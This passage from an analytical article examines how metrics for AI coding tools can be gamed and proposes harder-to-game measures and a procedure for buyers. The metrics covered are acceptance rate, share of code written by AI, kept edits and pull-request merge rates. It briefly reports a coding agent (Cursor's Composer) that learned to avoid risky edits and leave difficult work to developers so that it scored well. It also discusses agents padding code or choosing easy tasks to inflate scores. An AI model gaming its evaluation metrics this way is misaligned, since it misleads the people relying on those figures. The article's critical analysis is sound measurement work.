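The same problem affects claims about total output. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Dividing by 1.83 would reduce the increase to about 4.4 times. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the most recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output rose from 2.5 to eight times the 2024 level. But Kwa also describes colleagues using AI to build tools they would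 never have written by hand, such as one that diagrams a project's tasks. These tools have some value, but probably less per line than the code people used to write.

A company can also raise the share by setting targets for its staff. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that some Meta teams wanted 65% of their engineers to write more than three-quarters of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026. Engineers told Michigan Public that they felt pressure to make up work that appeared to use AI, and that they had to untangle their colleagues' AI-generated code. Under such a target, a developer who could fix a bug by changing one line has a reason to let an agent rewrite the whole function.

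A tool that writes a high share of the code also may not make a high share of the decisions. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a much lower figure for the work Claude leads than for the code it writes.

### Share of an agent's edits kept

For agents, Cursor's "Keep Rate" applies the idea of retention to whole tasks:

share of edits kept = agent's changes still in the code after a fixed time / all the agent's changes

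Measuring how much accepted code is kept can reveal work that a developer accepts and soon removes. But an agent can score well by avoiding risky edits, as Cursor's Composer learned to do, while leaving the difficult parts to the developer.

Padding can raise this metric too. If developers keep 80 of an agent's 100 lines, the share kept is 80%. If the agent adds 50 lines of comments and nobody removes them, the share rises to 87% (130 / 150).

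Code can also survive because nobody has noticed its faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of agent-introduced problems that can be detected by static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the program. The study found that 22.7% of these problems were still in the latest version of the code. A metric based on surviving edits counts such faults as successes. It also gives an abandoned project a high score, because almost every edit there survives.

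### Pull requests merged

Merge rates have become the most widely studied measure of coding agents, because pull requests in open-source projects are public:

merge rate = pull requests merged / pull requests opened

A merge usually requires someone to approve a complete change, so it should be better evidence than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. Pull requests from agents are also plentiful. Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

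*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents to popular open-source projects. The projects' maintainers merged 71.5% of them.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged overall | Documentation merged | New features merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% |
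| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 38% |

Every agent's documentation pull requests were merged more often than its pull requests for new features, so a vendor could raise its merge rate by steering its agent towards easy tasks. If Copilot had opened pull requests only for documentation and for automated build and test settings, its merge rate would have been about 61% instead of 43%, but it would have given developers no help with features or bugs.

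However, the mix of task types doesn't explain why Codex did so much better than Copilot. Applying Copilot's merge rate for each type of task to Codex's mix gives an overall rate of 43%, the same as Copilot's actual rate. Codex's tasks may still have been easier within each type, since one new feature can be much harder than another. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for different types of task became more similar later in a project's life, so the advantage of easy tasks may also shrink over time.

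Light review could explain part of Codex's lead. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that the median Codex pull request received a decision in under an hour, compared with 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted 1.39 reviews per Codex pull request and 4.94 per Copilot pull request, but warns that task complexity and project policies could account for the difference. Maintainers may also decide quickly because a change is obviously good, and a developer may have checked the work before the pull request existed. A vendor could exploit this by having its agent open a pull request only after the developer has approved the result, so that rejected attempts never enter the data.

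Outside open-source projects, the evidence on light review is mixed. The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found also involved more comments, so reviewers in those firms weren't just approving everything. But Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A reviewer with too much to read could easily start approving changes without checking them, which would raise the merge rate.

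A lack of review can also lower the rate. Ehsani and colleagues were able to classify 562 rejected pull requests, and 228 of them had received no meaningful human attention. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, 99 failed automated builds or tests, and only 34 were rejected because the code was incorrect or incomplete. Some rejections may have caused developers little trouble, for example if they had asked for two versions of a change and kept the better one.

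An agent might also raise its rate by splitting its work into smaller pull requests, since the rejected ones tended to be larger. One maintainer in the study asked for a large change to be split because it was too much to review. As with code completion, splitting can help the person checking the work, but it also interrupts them more often.

Merge rates also vary with the sample and the definition. About 7% of the pull requests in the study were still open, and excluding them raises the overall merge rate from 71.5% to 76.8%. The study found a gap of 24 percentage points between Codex and Claude Code, but Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding* reports nearly equal rates of 74.3% for Codex and 73.7% for Claude Code, based on more than 300,000 pull requests collected by the startup Modu.

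A fairer comparison holds the people and projects constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that did this and found that developers' Claude Code pull requests were merged less often than the ones they wrote themselves. The agents in these studies are older, so their merge rates are a poor guide to the quality of current agents.

### Four manipulations compared

The table shows how each manipulation would likely affect a vendor's score if the model didn't improve. A lower cancel rate counts as an improvement. For agents, hiding means not submitting doubtful work, and shortening means making smaller changes.

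| Metric | Hiding | Shortening | Padding | Choosing easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Improves | Improves | Little effect | Improves |
| Characters per opportunity | Worsens | Usually worsens | Improves | Worsens, unless skipped cases don't count |
| Ratio of completed code | Worsens | Usually worsens | Improves | Worsens |
| Retained characters | Worsens | Usually worsens | Improves if nobody deletes it | Worsens |
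| Explicit cancel rate | Improves | Probably improves | May worsen | Improves |
| Share of code written by AI | Worsens | Usually worsens | Improves | Improves if AI adds easy code, worsens if it only skips hard code |
| Share of agent's edits kept | Improves | Probably improves | Improves if nobody deletes it | Improves |
| Pull requests merged | Improves | Probably improves | May worsen | Improves |

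## Measurements that are harder to game

No single manipulation improves all of the metrics compared above, so a measurement that both rewards useful output and penalizes interruptions is harder to game than one that does only one of these.

### Six design principles

| Principle | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Divide by something the vendor can't shrink, such as hours of editing | Raising a rate by hiding suggestions or skipping hard positions |
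| Credit only useful code that lasts | Padding, and acceptances that the developer soon undoes |
| Charge for every suggestion shown | Flooding the developer with suggestions |
| Pair each metric with others that must not worsen | Buying a gain on one measure with a loss on another |
| Fix the definitions in advance | Raising the figure by recounting |
| Let someone other than the vendor measure | Picking favourable users, periods or formulas |

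Opportunities are a safer denominator than suggestions shown, but the vendor still decides what counts as an opportunity. JetBrains gives customers one rate that uses neither as its denominator. It divides the lines written by AI tools by the total lines written by AI tools and people. Hiding useful suggestions lowers this rate because developers then write more lines themselves. Padding still raises it, so the second principle is necessary.

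A metric should count accepted code only if it lasts long enough for the developer to check it. *Reading Between the Lines* found that participants later edited 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting, but 53% of those they had accepted intending to check them later. The paper recommends counting accepted suggestions that survive for a time, such as ten minutes. Deciding whether surviving code is useful is harder. A program can exclude comments from the count, though this ignores some good ones, but it can't reliably recognise a needless error check. Developers who rate a sample without knowing which tool wrote it would catch more of the needless code.

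The penalty for interruptions comes from an older idea in interface design, which *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) applies to agents that act without a prompt. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for interrupting the developer, and staying silent should be one of the options. The paper reviews public material on five deployed coding agents and finds no documentation of a meaningful interruption penalty or an explicit choice to stay silent, though some products may have these features without documenting them publicly.

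Pairing metrics works only if the vendor states how large a loss it will tolerate and then shows that the loss is smaller. If it only had to find "no significant change", it could get almost any filter approved by testing it on few people. JetBrains' late filter lowered the ratio of completed code by 9.6% in the Java test, but with 278 developers that result wasn't significant. A vendor that had to show the loss was below 3%, for example, would need a larger test. GitHub says it releases a new completion model only when statistically significant improvements hold up under real workloads. It tracks retained characters, the shown rate and latency as well as acceptance, but it doesn't say how much any of these may worsen.

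A metric's definition can change even when nobody is trying to improve the figure. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now include more of your active users* (2026) announced in June that reports would include people whose activity had reached GitHub's servers but whose editors had failed to report it. In July, GitHub began counting the lines suggested by Copilot's command-line tool, which had always appeared as zero. Both changes make the data more accurate, but a customer who compared spring with autumn could see more users and more suggested lines even if nobody had changed how they worked.

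### A scorecard for four tools

Suppose four tools use the same model. The baseline uses none of the manipulations described earlier, and each of the others uses one. The figures are invented and are per 1,000 opportunities.

| Tool | Shown | Accepted | Characters per acceptance | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 120 | 60 | 80% |
| Filtered | 60 | 48 | 60 | 85% |
| Shortened | 400 | 220 | 15 | 95% |
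| Padded | 400 | 112 | 110 | 75% |

Of the padded tool's retained characters, 5,000 are useless comments. The scorecard leaves these out, credits the tool with a quarter of a second for every other retained character, and charges it two seconds for every suggestion shown:

net time saved = 0.25 × useful retained characters − 2 × suggestions shown

The credit corresponds to typing about 48 words a minute. The charge is a guess at how long an average suggestion delays the developer.

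| Tool | Acceptance rate | Retained characters | Useful retained characters | Credit | Charge | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 5,760 | 5,760 | 1,440 s | 800 s | 640 s |
| Filtered | 80% | 2,448 | 2,448 | 612 s | 120 s | 492 s |
| Shortened | 55% | 3,135 | 3,135 | 784 s | 800 s | −16 s |
| Padded | 28% | 9,240 | 4,240 | 1,060 s | 800 s | 260 s |

Buyers would choose the filtered tool if they went by acceptance rate and the padded tool if they went by retained characters. The baseline does best on net time, though it comes third on acceptance rate. The shortened tool has nearly twice the baseline's acceptance rate, yet by this calculation its users would be slightly better off with no tool.

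A vendor could still game the scorecard by counting the padded tool's comments as useful. The tool's net saving would then rise from 260 to 1,510 seconds, putting it far ahead of the others. Pairing metrics doesn't solve this. A rule that retained characters must not fall by more than 5% would stop the filtered and shortened tools but let the padded one through, since its total is 60% above the baseline's with comments included, though 26% below without them. Someone outside the vendor therefore needs to judge what is useful, or at least check a sample of the vendor's judgements.

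### How much to charge for an interruption

The two-second charge is the weakest number in the scorecard. This table shows the net time saved with other charges.

| Charge per suggestion | Baseline | Filtered | Shortened | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1,420 s | 609 s | 764 s | 1,040 s |
| 1 s | 1,040 s | 552 s | 384 s | 660 s |
| 2 s | 640 s | 492 s | −16 s | 260 s |
| 3 s | 240 s | 432 s | −416 s | −140 s |
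| 4 s | −160 s | 372 s | −816 s | −540 s |

The baseline scores higher than the shortened and padded tools at every charge, because all three show 400 suggestions and the baseline's suggestions contain the most useful code. We can therefore tell that shortening and padding made this tool worse without knowing how harmful an interruption really is.

Compared with the filtered tool, the baseline shows 340 more suggestions and gains 3,312 useful characters from them, or 9.7 per suggestion, saving the developer about 2.4 seconds each. The baseline is better if an average suggestion holds the developer up for less time than that, and the filtered tool is better if the delay is longer. This applies the break-even probability reasoning to the whole batch of hidden suggestions.

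Published measurements of checking time fall both above and below 2.4 seconds per suggestion. The 21 participants in *Reading Between the Lines* spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions. An average session lasted 12.2 minutes and contained about 49 suggestions, which gives 3.4 seconds of checking per suggestion. At that rate, the filtered tool comes out well ahead, by 408 seconds to 80. However, 11 of the participants had never used Copilot, and all 21 worked on tasks the researchers had set. Experienced users working on their own code may well check faster.

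In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) asked nine people to type set sentences with and without suggestions, and compared how long the same keystroke took at the same place in the text. A correct suggestion delayed the keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. In a simulation using these delays, the best policy was to show every suggestion. But the participants knew what they had to type, so they could recognise a wrong word at a glance, whereas a programmer often has to work out whether a suggestion is correct. Chitnis and colleagues add that people don't like constant suggestions, so typing speed can't be all that matters to them.

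The penalty for interrupting a developer could be far higher for agents that send messages or open pull requests unasked. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work.

A vendor that uses its own logs to estimate the time developers spend checking suggestions will probably underestimate it, because the time between a suggestion appearing and the developer pressing Tab leaves out any checking done afterwards. In *Reading Between the Lines*, counting that later work raised the average checking time from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds for suggestions that participants had examined before accepting, and from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds for those they had put off examining.

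A flat charge may also be unfair to the shortened tool, since 15 characters should take less time to read than 60. But its charge would have to fall below 0.36 seconds to match the baseline's 640, and that seems too little time to read 15 characters of code. Ideally each suggestion would have its own charge, but checking times are hard to predict. The best model Mozannar and colleagues built had an R² of 0.13, which means it reduced the typical error by only about 7%. They call this not much better than guessing the median every time. This is a serious problem for a filter, which has to decide about one suggestion at a time. A scorecard needs only an average for each tool, so it can report results for a range of charges, as the table does.

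The sum leaves out everything that happens after the retention check, above all bugs. In 2022 the average Copilot user in GitHub's survey had 13,085 opportunities in four weeks. Over that many opportunities, the baseline's advantage over the filtered tool adds up to 32 minutes. One extra bug a month from the baseline that took half an hour to fix would cancel nearly all of it. The sum also omits the time colleagues spend reviewing the code and the ideas developers take from suggestions they reject. It measures the value of code only by the typing it saves, so a suggestion that saves someone 20 minutes of reading documentation scores no higher than a routine one of the same length.

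### Showing a sample of what the filter hides

The scorecard compares the filtered tool with an unfiltered baseline. A vendor that already uses a filter may no longer have that baseline, but it can estimate what users lose to the filter by showing them a small random sample of the suggestions it would normally hide.

In the example, the filter hides 3,400 suggestions per 10,000 opportunities. Suppose the vendor shows a random 5% of these, and developers accept 36 of the 170. Dividing 36 by 5% gives an estimated 720 acceptances lost to the filter, compared with the 480 the filtered tool gets. The vendor can also check how much of the extra code developers keep. If each acceptance leaves 46 useful characters, the filter is hiding code that would save 8,280 seconds to avoid 6,800 seconds of interruptions, and the vendor should relax it.

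To measure an acceptance rate of about 21% to within two percentage points, the vendor needs around 1,600 of these displays. It needs more in practice, because one developer's responses resemble each other, but a vendor with a few thousand users could still collect enough in a day or so. Most developers would hardly notice the experiment. A permanent 5% sample would also supply some of the unbiased training data that JetBrains collected by switching its filters off. Chitnis and colleagues did something similar in simulation, taking a random action 5% of the time to collect training data.

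The sample of hidden suggestions has to be random, because engineers who chose which ones to show might pick those that looked best or worst, which would invalidate the calculation. If the filter runs before the suggestion is generated, the vendor also has to pay to generate the sample. The method is harder to apply to a model like Cursor's Tab, which has learned to make no suggestion in some cases. There is then nothing to reveal, so the vendor would have to force the model to produce a suggestion.

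Even a proper sample measures acceptance only under the conditions in which it was taken. Developers who see few suggestions may pay more attention to each, so they might accept 21% of a small sample but a smaller share if the tool showed everything. The tool may also show them a hidden suggestion a few keystrokes later.

Manual requests, which many tools let developers make with a keyboard shortcut, provide another clue. In their 2024 study of a university plugin, de Moor and colleagues treated every such request as a moment when the developer wanted help, whatever happened next. Their test data contained 14 times as many manual requests as accepted automatic suggestions. If manual requests rise after a vendor tightens its filter, the filter is probably hiding too much. If they don't rise, the filter may still be hiding too much, because many developers never learn the shortcut.

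### Assigning developers, not suggestions

Random assignment can give wrong results if the vendor assigns individual suggestions. Suppose it hides 100 suggestions at random, and developers would have accepted 30 of them. The developers keep typing, the tool offers much the same code at the next pause, and they accept 20 of the repeats. A comparison of hidden and shown suggestions would show a loss of 30 acceptances, when developers had lost only 10. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a bad suggestion may make the developer ignore the next few, and those could belong to either group.

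JetBrains' early filter shows that such spillover can be large. It blocked about 20% of requests but cut the suggestions generated per user by only 13.8%, which implies that users produced about 8% more requests than before (0.862 / 0.80 = 1.08). The most likely reason is that when no suggestion appears, the developer keeps typing, and each further pause can trigger another request. De Moor and colleagues could detect the change because they had assigned each user to only one version.

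The same result shows a flaw in the scorecard. If a filter creates opportunities, 1,000 opportunities represent less work with the filtered tool than with the baseline. With 8% more opportunities, the filtered tool's saving for the same amount of work would rise from 492 to about 530 seconds. That doesn't change the ranking with a two-second deduction, but it could if the tools' scores were closer. Dividing the time saved by hours of editing would avoid the problem.

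Assigning users takes far more people because developers differ a great deal from one another, and a test has to average out those differences to detect the tool's effect. Halving the smallest effect a test can detect takes about four times as many users. That is why JetBrains could establish a 2.4% fall in the ratio of completed code with 3,511 developers but could not establish a 14% fall with about 200. De Moor and colleagues also treated the developer as the unit when they calculated statistical significance. A vendor that randomises by developer but analyses millions of suggestions as if they were independent will tend to find statistically significant effects where there are none.

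De Moor and colleagues had only 34 developers and five versions to compare in their 2024 study, so they randomly assigned a version for each coding session, with a new session starting after a break of more than 30 minutes. This compromise suits small groups because the same person can try several versions, which removes some of the difference between people. Switching at every request would have confused users. But habits carry over between sessions, and developers can't adapt to a filter that may be gone in the next one, so the design is better for measuring immediate reactions than lasting ones.

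Even when each developer is assigned to one tool, developers can affect each other. If one developer's tool pads the code, a colleague in the other group may have to review the extra code, which makes the unpadded tool look slower than it is. Assigning whole teams prevents most of this, but there are fewer teams than developers, so the test becomes less precise again.

### Comparing work with and without the tool

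None of these experiments shows whether the tool is worth having. Testing that requires having some developers work without it and comparing outcomes that matter to the buyer, such as how long tasks take and how many faults are found later.

GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* (2026) introduces an "adoption multiplier", which compares how many pull requests engaged Copilot users merge, and how quickly, with the same figures for people who have a licence but don't use it. GitHub's reference guide says it shows "the relative impact of deeper Copilot adoption", but people chose for themselves whether to use Copilot. Suppose full-time programmers merge ten pull requests a month and managers with a licence merge two. If the programmers use Copilot and the managers don't, the multiplier is five even if Copilot makes no difference.

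Random assignment removes this problem but creates others. METR found that developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR also reports that one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and that some people did different amounts of testing and documentation depending on whether they could use it. In those cases the recorded times don't refer to equivalent work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that more people would refuse to take part and that the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed task also stops people from holding tasks back, but those who dislike working without AI can still refuse, and the result says less about people's ordinary work.

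Refusals should be a smaller problem for in-editor suggestions, because developers who can keep their agents would probably give up the suggestions for a few weeks without much complaint. A buyer choosing between two products can avoid the problem entirely by comparing them directly, if it doesn't need to know the total benefit of either.

Precision is harder to get because, by the earlier estimate, detecting a 10% change in task time takes about 290 people in each group if each person is measured once. With 50 in each group, a company could detect only a change of about 24%, and most differences between completion tools are probably smaller. Measuring each developer on many tasks helps, as does having each one work both with and without the tool in random order. But a short trial of either kind will end before most bugs appear, so the company has to keep tracking reversions and bug reports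 for the code written during it.

### A procedure for buyers

Most buyers see only a dashboard and can't run the vendor's experiments. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* tells administrators that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions indicates that they are "relevant and useful". The filtered tool would pass that test with its 80% rate, although it supplies less than half as much useful code as the baseline. The counts behind the rate are more informative, because each manipulation changes them differently. This table compares the three manipulated tools with the baseline.

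| Tool | Suggestions shown | Suggestions accepted | Accepted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −85% | −60% | −60% |
| Shortened | No change | +83% | −54% |
| Padded | No change | −7% | +71% |

Buyers can use patterns like these to decide what to check next, but the patterns don't prove that the vendor is gaming its figures. A filter may be a reasonable response to complaints, and longer suggestions may be better ones.

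1. Save the metric definitions and software versions on the day the comparison starts, and read the vendor's change log before comparing two periods. If a definition has changed, compare only the periods on the same side of the change.

2. Export the raw counts and divide them by developers and working days. GitHub's dashboards show how many completions appeared and how many developers accepted, but not opportunities, hidden suggestions or retained characters. Its exports include a record for each user, with separate rows for each feature, so a buyer can isolate code completion. They count lines and not characters, so they will miss suggestions that get shorter within a line.

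3. Ask the vendor for what the dashboard leaves out. The most useful figures are the acceptance rate in a random sample of hidden suggestions, and the change in retained characters in its latest A/B test, with the number of users and a confidence interval. If the vendor can't supply them, give no weight to a rising acceptance rate.

4. Check what survives in the company's own code. Cursor's *Usage Analytics* describes how Cursor matches the lines its tools wrote against the same developer's later commits, and Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* lets enterprise customers export the counts for each commit. Automatic formatting can break the match, so a team that reformats its code may appear to use less AI than it does. Take about 100 AI-written passages that are at least a month old, mix them with passages written by people, and ask developers who don't know the source to mark anything unnecessary.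 A sample of that size would put a true padding rate of 20% somewhere between about 12% and 28%, which is enough to catch a tool like the padded one.

5. Draw lots for access. Few companies switch on a new tool for everyone at once, and choosing the order of teams at random turns an ordinary rollout into an experiment. Compare all the developers in the teams that got the tool with all those in the teams still waiting, including people who had access and never used it. Dropping the non-users would bring back the flaw in the adoption multiplier.

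6. Decide before looking at the results what would justify renewing the contract, and don't set staff targets for any of the metrics. A developer who has to reach a certain acceptance rate can do so by pressing Tab and deleting the code afterwards.
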